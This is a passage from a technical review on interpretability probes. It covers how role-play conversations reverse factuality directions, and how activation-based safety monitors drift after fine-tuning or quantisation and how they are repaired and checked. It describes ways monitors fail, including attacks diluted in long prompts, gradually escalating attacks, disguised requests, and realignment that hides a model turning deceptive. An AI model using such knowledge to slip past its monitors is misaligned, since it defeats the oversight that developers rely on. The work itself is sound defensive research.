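| General facts | 99.0% | 11.8% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| The model's identity | 90.0% | 26.7% | 86.7% | 63.3% |
| Consciousness | 86.4% | 45.5% | 36.4% | – |
| Chakras | 77.8% | – | – | 0% |

For consciousness, "correct" includes denying that the model has subjective experiences, which is a contested question. The chakras conversation is the clearer case.

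Who had written the text made little difference. The scores reversed in much the same way when Gemma was given the user's side of the consciousness conversation and wrote its own replies. Gemma's role in the conversation mattered more. In a scripted argument between two copies of a model about whether they were conscious, the margin swung back and forth depending on which copy was speaking.

The change was also partly reversible. At the end of the chakras conversation, the researchers added an exchange in which the user announces an evaluation and the model criticises its earlier replies. The margin on chakra questions moved substantially back towards the correct answers but did not become reliably positive. Unexpectedly, the margin on general questions fell, although Gemma still answered 94.8% of them correctly.

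Stories changed the margin much less than conversations did. It hardly changed after the model told a science fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun. A story about a language model named Gemma becoming conscious changed it more, but still far less than the conversations did. This suggests that playing a role matters more than having the claims in the context. However, the stories and conversations contained different claims, so a better comparison would use the same claims in both.

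The reversal appeared at around layer 24 to 26, where a probe could first reliably identify factual answers, and continued through the later layers. It was somewhat weaker in the 12B version of Gemma 3 and mostly absent in the 4B version, which may just be worse at using a long context. Qwen3 14B couldn't serve as a check on the conversations because it answered only 52.2% of the consciousness questions correctly to begin with.

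### Steering at different turns

The factuality direction comes from activations at the answer token, so it can't show what makes the model choose an answer. For steering, Lampinen and colleagues trained a second probe at the token before the answer to predict whether the right answer was "Yes" or "No".

With no prior conversation, adding this direction made Gemma more likely to say "Yes" to questions about both topics. After the chakras conversation, it made Gemma more likely to say "No", but after the consciousness conversation it still made "Yes" more likely. The factuality margin had reversed in both conversations, but the steering effect had reversed in only one, so a change in what one direction detects doesn't reliably predict the effect of adding another.

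Steering along the same direction can have opposite effects at different points in a conversation, even with fixed weights, because later layers are not linear. Suppose f is the activation along the steering direction, and attention supplies a second number, r, which is 1 at the start and −1 after a certain conversation. If later layers add f × r to the score for "Yes", raising f by 2 raises that score by 2 at first and lowers it by 2 afterwards. This example is invented, and Lampinen and colleagues did not identify the real mechanism. In attribution graphs, one latent's influence on another also varies with the prompt.

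### Whether the direction ever meant factuality

Lampinen and colleagues' refitting rules out one alternative label for the direction, "the answer the game requires". But truth may correlate with other properties in the training questions, and the probe could have learned one of those instead.

*Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple statements and found that those at layers 4 to 10 almost always ranked false negated statements above true ones. Probes at the middle layers did not have this fault. In *Not One Belief*, Tran (2026) trained a probe on whether Qwen2.5-7B's first answers were correct, froze it, and then had the user ask again. The probe's score rose on 79 of the 80 questions that the model got wrong both times, though a measure of truth should not rise when a model repeats a mistake. Tran concludes that the score tracks whichever answer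 the model keeps, but in four other models the pattern did not hold on held-out questions.

von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, tested for such confusions directly. In one test, the prompt asks for a number in square brackets, and the probe has to compare a correct sum in round brackets with a wrong one in square brackets. On Llama 3.3 70B, all but one of the earlier probes they tested tended to rank the wrong sums higher, so they were following obedience to instructions more than truth.

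Their own probe closely resembles the refitted direction. They trained it on simple facts and on questions accompanied by an instruction to always give the wrong answer. The table compares its AUROC with that of a probe trained on nearly the same facts but without those questions. Both AUROCs are for Gemma 3 27B, the model Lampinen and colleagues used in their main experiments.

| What competes with the truth | Without forced wrong answers | With forced wrong answers |
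|---|---|---|
| The answer in the required format | 0.035 | 0.988 |
| The more likely answer | 0.836 | 1.000 |
| A character's private belief | 0.000 | 0.999 |
| The view of a role the model is playing | 0.668 | 0.900 |

This kind of training can therefore remove several confusions at once. If the refitted factuality direction is also free of them, obedience and likelihood probably don't explain why it reversed. But Lampinen and colleagues didn't run these tests on it.

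### Whether it follows a role's beliefs

Even with opposite day examples in the training data, the direction could represent what the speaker believes rather than what is true. Someone playing the game still believes that the sun is larger than the Earth, so the speaker's belief and the fact agree in every training example, with or without the game. They differ only when the model plays someone who is sincerely wrong, as in the chakras conversation.

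A direction that represents what the current speaker believes would fit most of the results. Scores for general facts should stay stable, because a believer in chakras still knows that sound can't cross a vacuum. The scores should swing as the two debaters take turns, but change little after a story, because someone who writes a story doesn't believe it. Lampinen and colleagues favour an explanation based on role-play, which they distinguish from a deeper change in what the model knows or believes.

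Other experiments with roles found smaller effects. The last row of the table above comes from 15 personas, including a flat-earther and a medieval physician. Von Klinski and colleagues placed the factual answer and the persona's answer after the persona's prompt, and their probe usually ranked the factual one higher. The weakest result for Gemma 3 27B was 0.693, for a wizard from the Harry Potter books. The second-to-last row describes a character such as Nora, who privately thinks that 7 × 6 is 13. The probe trained without forced wrong answers ranked the character's answer above the true one every time, so a probe can follow a character's beliefs. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe trained the same way did not follow them and scored 1.000.

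*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) tested Llama 3.3 70B playing historical figures. It compared falsehoods the figure would have accepted, such as the existence of a luminiferous aether for Darwin, with falsehoods on similar topics that the figure would have rejected. When the model was prompted to play the role, the accepted falsehoods scored higher on the probe relative to the rejected ones for all 15 roles. But the shift was small, and they still scored in the range of falsehoods.

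These results may be compatible with the reversal in the chakras conversation, because a prompt that assigns a role differs from a long exchange in which the model has apparently argued for the claims itself. von Klinski and colleagues tested only single-turn conversations, and they took activations at the end of a full sentence, not at "Yes" or "No". *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats* (2025) found that truth probes worked well on short conversations ending in a lie but less well when the lie came earlier, which also suggests that position matters. Running von Klinski and colleagues' probe on the chakras conversation would show whether their training recipe or their shorter prompts made the difference.

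### Whether the representation was reorganised

The model might also have stored facts along the direction at first and then stored them differently as the conversation went on. Rotating the whole factuality axis would have disturbed the general questions too, so any such change was probably limited to the topic.

Context can rearrange particular concepts. Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *ICLR*, assigned unrelated words such as "apple" and "sand" to positions on an invented grid or ring, then gave Llama-3.1-8B long lists of neighbouring words. They measured how well the activations matched the new layout with the Dirichlet energy,

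E = Σ ‖hᵢ − hⱼ‖²

summed over linked pairs of words. Suppose the layout links apple to car and car to bird, and their activations are the single numbers 0, 5 and 1. The energy is 25 + 16 = 41. If the activations become 0, 1 and 2, it falls to 2. In the real model, the energy reached its minimum shortly before accuracy at predicting a valid neighbour began to rise quickly. In one ring, "apple" and "orange" were close together at layer 6 but almost opposite each other by layer 26.

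Park and colleagues found a different result for the days of the week, which models represent as a ring in calendar order. When they supplied text that linked the days in a shuffled order, the first two principal components kept the calendar ring, while the third and fourth contained the new one. With enough context, the model's predictions followed the new order. A direction for calendar position would therefore have kept its input role while the model's behaviour changed, which is the reverse of the problem in the chakras conversation.

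Lepori, Linzen and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* that open models encode meanings defined in the prompt but often fail to use them in simple tasks.

In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2025) measured how much activations depend on context in ordinary text. A weighted sum of the activations at the previous 500 tokens could reproduce up to 80% of the variation in the current one, though 500 unrelated vectors in a space of 2,304 dimensions would reproduce about 22% by chance. They also found that activations vary in more dimensions later in a text, whereas SAE training assumes that tokens are independent and that about the same number of latents are active throughout. Their alternative, Temporal Feature Analysis, splits each activation into a part that can be predicted from earlier tokens and a remainder, and assumes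 independence only for the remainder. These measurements show that a latent's activation can depend heavily on earlier text, but they do not show that its label becomes false.

Evidence about how models represent truth is harder to interpret. In *How Context Shapes Truth*, Adarsh, Maistro and Lioma (2026) had four models support or refute statements, with and without a relevant passage. For each statement, they subtracted the activation for the false response from the activation for the true one, then measured the angle between the resulting vectors with and without the passage. The two vectors were almost at right angles in early layers and closest in direction in the middle layers. Passages that contradicted the model's knowledge changed the vector's direction more than passages that agreed with it.

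The angle between a statement's two vectors would be the same even if every truth label were wrong, because swapping "true" and "false" reverses both vectors. The result shows that context changes how models represent the difference between supporting a statement and refuting it, but that difference may have little to do with truth.

*Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* gives more direct evidence that a role can change the direction for a concept. The study recomputed vectors for traits such as assertiveness under different personas and found that the vectors differed consistently. These differences were accompanied by differences in steering and probe performance.

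A statement's position along a truth direction should also change sometimes with context. For example, "The children are wet" is more likely to be true once the text has described them playing in water. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) found that probes on Llama 2 and OLMo models responded to such premises, as they should, but often also to unrelated sentences.

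### Tests that would separate the explanations

A useful experiment would train a single probe on topic questions asked both before and after several conversations, labelled by fact, and test it on conversations it hadn't seen. If the probe worked both before and after, the model would have kept a stable direction for the facts, and the earlier probe would have been tracking something else. If separate probes worked before and after but no single probe did, that would be good evidence of reorganisation. If no probe worked after a conversation, a linear probe might no longer be able to recover the facts.

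Training a new probe for each setting wouldn't be enough. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a prompt about deceiving rivals and refitted a probe on the ally cases in each. On the rival cases, the refitted probes' AUROC for the truth ranged from 0.080 to 1.000, as though some prompts had reversed the representation. One fixed probe scored between 0.875 and 1.000 on all 14 versions. On the prompt where the refitted probe scored 0.080, the fixed one scored 0.986, and both were perfect on allies. But a fixed probe can also fail, as it did when a Gemma model had to work out the secret bit by comparing two numbers. A direction from the original game scored as low as 0.282 there, while new probes reached 1.000.

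Researchers could distinguish a role's beliefs from its answers by continuing the chakras conversation with a sceptic whom the believer wants to deceive. The believer would deny that chakras exist while still believing in them. A direction for the role's beliefs should keep ranking "Yes, chakras exist" higher, whereas a direction for the answer the role gives should switch to "No". A direction for facts would rank "No" higher before and after the sceptic arrives.

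None of these tests would show that the model uses the direction. Researchers could test this with the method of Schouten and colleagues, who moved the activation for a premise along a truth direction and checked whether the score of a related conclusion also changed. Their results suggest that it did, and that models use such directions to draw inferences from context. Making the same edit to a claim about chakras early in the conversation would test whether the direction helps produce the later answers or only reflects them.

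## Monitors that rely on fixed interpretations

A safety monitor built from a probe keeps the same direction and label while developers compress and fine-tune the model it monitors. In a systematic test from June 2026, fine-tuning noticeably weakened almost half of the monitors, but compression had little effect. Repairing the weakened monitors required no labelled data. However, the repair works by imitating the old monitor, so it can't reveal that the old label has become false.

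### How a probe works as a monitor

The monitor takes an activation h that the model computes anyway and raises an alarm if

w·h + b > τ

The developer fits the direction w and the offset b to labelled examples, then chooses the threshold τ to balance missed cases against false alarms.

Google uses such probes in its public Gemini products. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) developed them on Gemini 2.5 Flash to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They chose the threshold that minimised a weighted average of error rates, with a weight of 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on legitimate security questions. False alarms on ordinary traffic get the largest weight because attacks are very rare, so even a low rate of false alarms would affect many harmless users.

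The probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model that reads the same prompts. When Gemini 2.5 Flash judged only the prompts on which the probe was unsure, the combination made slightly fewer weighted errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost. (The error bars on this comparison are wide.)

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar system at Anthropic. A linear probe screens every exchange with Claude and passes suspicious ones to a second stage, which combines a probe with a separate classifier. In a trial on real traffic, where it could not block anything, the system flagged 0.05% of exchanges. It needed about a fortieth of the computation of an earlier design, in which a language model read everything. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Anthropic was deploying probes to flag misuse while Claude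 writes. Anthropic says that getting this information takes almost no extra computation, because the model already computes the activations the probes use.

When the developer updates the model, h changes but w, b and τ don't. The monitor keeps working only if harmful requests still score higher than harmless ones and the threshold still falls between them. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, calls the first condition the preserved-representation assumption. The label must also remain correct, because a probe can keep separating two groups of inputs even when "harmful" no longer describes either group.

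### Frozen probes after twelve updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes on the chat versions of Gemma 2 2B and Qwen2.5-7B, updated the models, and applied the same probes to the new activations. One monitor detected harmful prompts, another detected personal information, and a third detected high-stakes situations in prompts written from templates. The fourth, called refusal-compliance, separated dangerous prompts from safe ones that sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a Python process.

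Five of the twelve updates were forms of quantisation, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits. Three were LoRA fine-tunes for general instructions, safety and privacy, and three more were the same LoRAs merged permanently into the weights. The last was a QLoRA, a LoRA trained on top of a quantised model. With six layers and five probes per layer, this gives 2,880 combinations, or cells. Duan ran only 2,520 of them because some quantised versions of Gemma weren't available.

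| Update | Cells | Median change in AUROC | AUROC fell by 0.05 or more | AUROC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantisation | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Weight-only quantisation (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantised weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
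| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The merged LoRAs are more a check on the method than separate evidence, since merging leaves the model's function the same apart from rounding. Fine-tuning need not preserve what the model computes, but quantisation is meant to, and Duan suggests this is why quantisation does little harm.

AUROC fell by at least 0.05 in 57% of cells for the personal information monitor, 36% for harmful prompts, 21% for high-stakes situations and 8% for refusal-compliance. A third of all the cells come from quantisation, where AUROC fell that much in only 16 of 840. So for fine-tuning alone, the rate must be at least 82% for personal information and at most 12% for refusal-compliance.

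Part of this gap comes from the AUROC scale. If both classes have bell-shaped scores with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where d is the distance between the class means, measured in units of that spread, and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The typical refusal-compliance probe started at 0.993, so it has to lose about 35% of its separation d before its AUROC falls by 0.05. The typical privacy probe started at 0.848 and has to lose only 19%. Converting the median changes in the same way, privacy probes lost roughly 31% of their separation and refusal-compliance probes roughly 8%. Privacy monitors are still clearly more fragile, but by a factor of about four instead of seven. One likely reason is that two of the seven fine-tunes trained the model to rewrite text containing personal information, which is exactly what this monitor has to detect.

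AUROC can also make the damage look too small when a monitor must keep false alarms rare. For high-stakes situations, AUROC fell by a median of only 0.014, but the share of high-stakes prompts caught at a 1% false-alarm rate fell by a median of 12 percentage points.

Duan trained new probes on the updated activations in 42 cells to find out whether fine-tuning had erased the information or only moved it. The new probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUROC. For example, if a frozen probe's AUROC had fallen from 0.95 to 0.85, a 98% recovery would bring a new probe's AUROC to 0.948. Linear probes could therefore still detect the distinctions in the updated models, but along different directions.

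Recovery isn't always this complete. *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training* (2026) followed a model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks. By the end, a frozen probe's score had fallen from 0.864 to 0.714. A probe refitted at each checkpoint scored 0.792, so refitting recovered about half of the loss.

### A good ranking with a bad threshold

Tsatsos found much less damage from what was probably heavier training. Tsatsos trained a probe to detect unsafe prompts on each of four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. Tsatsos then applied the same probe to the chat version and to a reasoning model that DeepSeek had made by fine-tuning the base on 800,000 examples. AUROC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027.

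The two results conflict less than they seem to. Tsatsos trained probes on XSTest, the prompt set Duan used for the refusal-compliance monitor, which rarely failed. Tsatsos also picked the best layer for each probe, whereas Duan's figures include all six layers.

The direction from safe to unsafe prompts had turned by 17 to 35 degrees, but the size of the turn didn't predict the change in AUROC. Even a large angle may do little harm. If the two classes form round clouds of equal size, a probe at an angle θ to the best direction keeps a fraction cos θ of the separation between them. At 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which lowers an AUROC of 0.93 only to about 0.90. In the reasoning models, the old probes kept 88% to 98% of the separation, more than this formula predicts. The angle between the old and new directions is therefore a poor test of whether a monitor has failed.

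A monitor's threshold can fail even when its scores rank prompts perfectly. As with the factuality scores in the previous section, lowering every score by the same amount leaves the ranking unchanged but can put every harmful prompt below the threshold, so the monitor never raises an alarm.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* (2026) reports a failure like this in models whose safety training had been damaged by fine-tuning. Across layers and training runs, a frozen probe's AUROC ranged from 0.824 to 0.942, but its accuracy at the old threshold fell as low as 0.500, no better than guessing. Resetting the threshold with 100 harmless prompts raised the lowest accuracy to 0.595 and left the highest nearly unchanged at 0.850. A classifier that used only the words of the prompt had an AUROC of 0.813, nearly as high as the weakest frozen probe's.

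Thresholds also fail when the same model is given different text. Tsatsos set a threshold that caught 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest. The same threshold caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts from another collection, OR-Bench.

### Quantisation and single latents

Quantisation may do more harm to monitors that use individual SAE latents. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) rounded the weights of Gemma 2 2B to fewer and fewer bits and applied the same SAE each time. A latent counted as surviving if its activations before and after rounding had a correlation above 0.9 on the same text. Of the active latents, 99% survived at 8 bits, 81% at 7 bits, 51% at 6 bits and 12% at 4 bits. All the latents that didn't survive at 6 bits were still partly preserved, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9.

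At 7 bits, the model's perplexity improved by 5.6%, so a developer who checked only how well the model predicts text would have noticed nothing wrong. But the improvement may be a quirk of the evaluation, because the original model's perplexity was 46 even under the more favourable of two procedures. The loss Chen and colleagues measured for the same model on web text corresponds to a perplexity of about 12.

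Rounding to 4 bits ruined most latents, while 4-bit quantisation hardly affected the probes. This is partly because the latent study simulated a simple kind of rounding, which does more damage than the methods developers normally use. The study also required a correlation of 0.9, which is stricter than requiring a probe to rank two classes. A probe also adds up thousands of entries, whose rounding errors partly cancel. Strong latents did much better than weak ones. At 6 bits, 92% of latents in the top quarter by peak activation survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. A monitor that relies on one weak latent therefore needs its own test after quantisation.

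### Realigning the new activations

Duan also repaired stale probes without new labels. The method runs the same unlabelled prompts through the old model and the updated one, and fits a matrix A that turns each new activation h′ back into the old activation h. The monitor then uses the score

w·(Ah′) + b

One standard way to find A is direct matching by least squares, as in model stitching, but between two versions of one model.

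Suppose the old activation is (harm, length), the probe is w = (1, 0), and fine-tuning swaps the two entries. A harmful prompt with the old activation (2, 3) now has the activation h′ = (3, 2). The frozen probe gives it a score of 3, which is its length. A matrix A, fitted to map new activations back to old ones, swaps the entries back and restores the score of 2. Since w·(Ah′) = (Aᵀw)·h′, the developer can instead use Aᵀw = (0, 1) as the new probe direction, which gives the same score without adding computation when the probe runs.

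Duan tried this on 216 cells covering all four monitors. In 105 of them the probe had not lost enough AUROC to need repair, and realignment repaired the other 111. A cell counted as repaired if it regained half of the lost AUROC or rose above 0.70, which is lenient, but typical results were much better. Privacy probes returned to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the updates, and probes for harmful prompts to 0.954–0.958, compared with 0.951. (These figures are for the best label-free result, and picking the best would normally require labels.) Random rotations and maps fitted to mismatched pairs made the probes worse, so the repair depended on pairing each new activation with the right old one.

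Fitting A by least squares and then computing Aᵀw gives the same direction as fitting a new probe to predict the old monitor's score, w·h, from h′. Realignment therefore trains a new probe on the old monitor's scores. It can restore what the old monitor detected, but it also copies the old monitor's mistakes.

### Describing inputs by their angles to examples

A different approach is to build the monitor on quantities that should change less between models. Relative representations, which Moschella and colleagues introduced in 2023, describe an input by how close it is to a fixed list of example inputs, called anchors. Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, use the angle between activations as the distance. For anchors a₁, …, aₖ, the new description of an input x is

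r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))]

where angle(u, v) = arccos(u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖)). A probe then reads these k angles in place of the activation.

Suppose the first anchor is a harmful request with the activation (1, 0) and the second is a harmless one with the activation (0, 1). An input with the activation (0.87, 0.5) is 30 degrees from the first and 60 degrees from the second, so a probe that picks the smaller angle classes it as harmful. If another model rotates all three activations, the angles don't change. The other model's activations can also have a different number of dimensions, because the probe always reads k numbers. Bakker and Louizos join the activations from all layers into one long vector before computing the angles, so they don't have to match layers between models.

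Probes trained on one model were applied unchanged to others, and the results were averaged. The new model only has to process the anchors once, without labels. The table gives AUROCs on several tasks. The last column is for a source model chosen by how well its probe worked on the other source models.

| What the probe predicts | Probe from the same model | Probe from another model | Chosen source model |
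|---|---|---|---|
| Correct option, MMLU | 0.962 | 0.959 | 0.962 |
| Correct option, TruthfulQA | 0.891 | 0.725 | 0.731 |
| Whether a maths solution will be right | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.780 |
| Unsafe reply, BeaverTails prompts | 0.949 | – | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply, Toxic-chat prompts | 0.875 | – | 0.836 |

As a control, they moved ordinary probes for the trivia tasks between Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, whose activations have the same number of dimensions. The probes performed at chance, as the quarter-turn example predicts for raw coordinates. The affine maps from earlier sections also solve this problem, but they need a new fit for every pair of models.

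The fall on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, comes mostly from one model, Llama-3.2-3B. Every imported probe scored close to chance on this model, although a probe trained on the model itself worked well. Llama-3.2-3B also answered the fewest of these questions correctly. One explanation is that the imported probes had learned to detect which option a model is about to choose. In an accurate source model, this is nearly always the correct option, an ambiguity that Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing. In a model that is often wrong, the chosen option is often not the correct one. Probes trained explicitly to predict the chosen option transferred almost perfectly, with AUROCs of at least 0.98, which supports this explanation. If it is right, the imported probes still detected the chosen option in Llama-3.2-3B, and the error was in interpreting it as the correct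 option. Comparing the imported probes' scores with Llama-3.2-3B's actual choices would test this.

In another failure, probes for whether a maths solution would be right had an AUROC of 0.524 on GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, compared with 0.787 for a probe trained on that model. Bakker and Louizos say a possible cause is that the model sends each token through only some of its parts. But angles can also change when no information is lost. In the earlier toy example, networks A and D both represented language and harm, but with the sizes swapped. A harmful French request and a harmful English one are 143 degrees apart in A and 37 degrees apart in D. A probe that relies on angles can't correct for this, although a linear map could.

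Bakker and Louizos also fine-tuned two Qwen2.5 models to refuse harmful requests and measured how much the AUROC of frozen probes fell on XSTest. Each range covers four versions of the fine-tuning.

| Model | Ordinary probe, one layer | Angles, one layer | Angles, six layers joined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.080 to 0.098 | 0.040 to 0.074 | 0.033 to 0.042 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.048 to 0.081 | 0.065 to 0.130 | 0.001 to 0.012 |

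The joined version is clearly the most robust. But this may come more from joining layers than from using angles, because the one-layer angles did worse than ordinary probes in the larger model. An ordinary probe on the same six layers would be the right comparison. These tests also kept the anchors' activations from the old model, so if fine-tuning had rotated all the activations, the angles to the old anchors would have changed too. Recomputing the anchors in the updated model often helped the one-layer version but not the joined one.

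The first column also shows that XSTest probes aren't always stable. They lost much more here than they did for Tsatsos, and Duan's equivalent monitor rarely lost this much. Whether a monitor keeps working seems to depend on both the particular fine-tuning and what the monitor detects, so a good result after one update is weak evidence that the monitor will work after the next.

### A moved signal and a false label

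An update can move a signal, so that the model still distinguishes the same inputs but along a different direction. A saved test set will reveal this change, and realignment can fix it. A feature's label can also become false in ways that realignment doesn't fix and may even hide.

Suppose a monitor gives harmful requests a score of 1 and everything else −1. After fine-tuning, the model treats harmful requests disguised as fiction exactly like harmless stories, and nothing else changes. If the alignment prompts contain no disguised requests, the old and new activations match on those prompts, so the alignment matrix A is the identity and the fit has no error. The repaired monitor then misses every disguised request. Adding disguised requests to the alignment prompts would produce a large error on those requests, but no matrix could fix it, because their new activations are identical to those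 of harmless stories.

Monitors for the model's own behaviour have a worse problem, because repairing them can suppress a correct alarm. Suppose a probe detects when the model is about to deceive the user. The old model answered a set of questions honestly, with a score of −2, and the updated model answers them deceptively, with a score of 2. The frozen probe is right both times. But if these questions are among the alignment prompts, the repair is fitted to undo the change from −2 to 2 as if it were drift.

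In Duan's main tests, an update couldn't change the correct labels, because all four describe what the prompt contains. The stability of the refusal-compliance monitor therefore shows that the probe still recognises dangerous prompts, but not that it can predict what an updated model will refuse.

A label may also have been partly wrong from the start. At their default threshold, Tsatsos's probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, but also 29% to 42% of harmless prompts that only sound harmful. After distillation, they flagged 38% to 68% of these harmless prompts. "Sounds harmful" would be a more accurate label for much of what the probes detect. Realigning such a probe would restore its original errors too, such as a false alarm on a harmless question about poisons.

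### Checks after an update

| Possible failure | Check | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Scores have shifted | Compare the alarm rate with its target and reset the threshold | Unlabelled traffic that is almost all harmless |
| The direction has moved | Measure the frozen probe's AUROC in the new model | The saved test set, if its labels describe the prompts |
| The information is gone | Train a new probe and compare | A labelled training set |
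| The label is false | Test cases on which the label and its likely rivals disagree | New examples and new labels |

Resetting the threshold takes little labour but can require a lot of traffic. If the threshold is set for 5% false alarms using 100 harmless prompts, only about five prompts will score above it, so the true rate could easily be 3% or 8%. *Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* reports actual rates of 4% to 9% for this target. At a rate of 0.05%, like the one in Anthropic's system, 40,000 exchanges would produce about 20 alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within roughly a fifth of its value. None of this measures how many harmful requests the monitor misses.

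Running the monitor on the saved test set with the new model can show whether its accuracy has dropped. With 150 examples of each class and an AUROC near 0.9, the standard error is about 0.02, so a fall of 0.05 is usually visible. With 50 of each, the standard error is about 0.03, and the same fall could be noise. For a prompt monitor, this test requires a few hundred runs of the new model and no new labelling. For a monitor of the model's own behaviour, someone has to label the new model's replies, because the old labels describe the old model's replies. Bakker and Louizos used a separate safety model, Llama Guard 3, to label replies as safe or unsafe, which is much cheaper than human labelling but copies that model's errors.

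Developers with many monitors could test the riskiest first. Duan trained a predictor to rank cells by expected damage, using only information available before testing the updated model. When a developer could recheck 30% of cells, the ranking found up to 38 percentage points more of the large falls than simpler methods. On a model it had not been trained on, though, the predictor was only slightly better than a lookup table, so it can't replace measurement.

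Realignment requires unlabelled prompts and either the old model or its saved activations. The prompts should leave out behaviour that the update was meant to change. The developer still needs labels afterwards to confirm that the repair worked.

Checking the label takes the most work because someone has to think of the alternatives. For "harmful request", the test set needs harmless prompts that sound alarming and harmful ones that sound innocent. In a two-stage system like those at Google and Anthropic, the second classifier can't replace this test set because it never receives requests that the probe confidently scores as harmless. Sending it a random sample of those requests wouldn't help much. If one request in 10,000 is harmful, a 1% sample of a million requests contains about one harmful request, so test cases with known answers are far more efficient.

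### Checks during long conversations

A monitor can also fail between updates. Kramár and colleagues found that a linear probe that averages its score over all tokens missed 99% of attacks hidden in very long prompts. Suppose an attack has 20 tokens that each score 5, and every other token scores −1. The average is 0.2 in a 100-token prompt, above a threshold of 0, but about −0.99 in a 10,000-token prompt. Their chosen probe instead takes the highest weighted average over any ten neighbouring tokens, and it missed only 3% of the attacks. Taking a maximum gives a long harmless prompt more chances to set off an alarm. One design that did this flagged 82% of such prompts, but the chosen probe flagged 1.2%.

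The chosen probe missed 26% of conversations that turned malicious gradually, compared with 9% of short attacks, even though its training data included gradual ones. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reads the text itself, missed 14%.

In most of these failures, the monitor misses something. The factuality direction that Lampinen and colleagues studied instead came to rank false answers above true ones. Realignment can't fix either problem, because the weights haven't changed and there is no older model to align to. Resetting the threshold can't fix the factuality direction either, because it doesn't change how the answers are ranked.

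A developer can repeat the labelled test inside conversations by copying a conversation at several points, adding test questions with known answers to each copy, and measuring the probe's AUROC at each point. For a monitor of harmful requests, the added questions would be harmful and harmless requests. The conversations should include some in which the model plays a role or comes to defend a false claim, like those that reversed the factuality scores.

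The amount of extra computation depends on whether the developer stores the model's intermediate results. Adding 100 test questions of 30 tokens each to a 20,000-token conversation means processing 3,000 extra tokens if the model can reuse those results, and about two million if it has to reread the conversation for every question. Even with reuse, the questions add 15% more tokens at each point tested, which is manageable for a sample of conversations before release but a heavy load for every live one.
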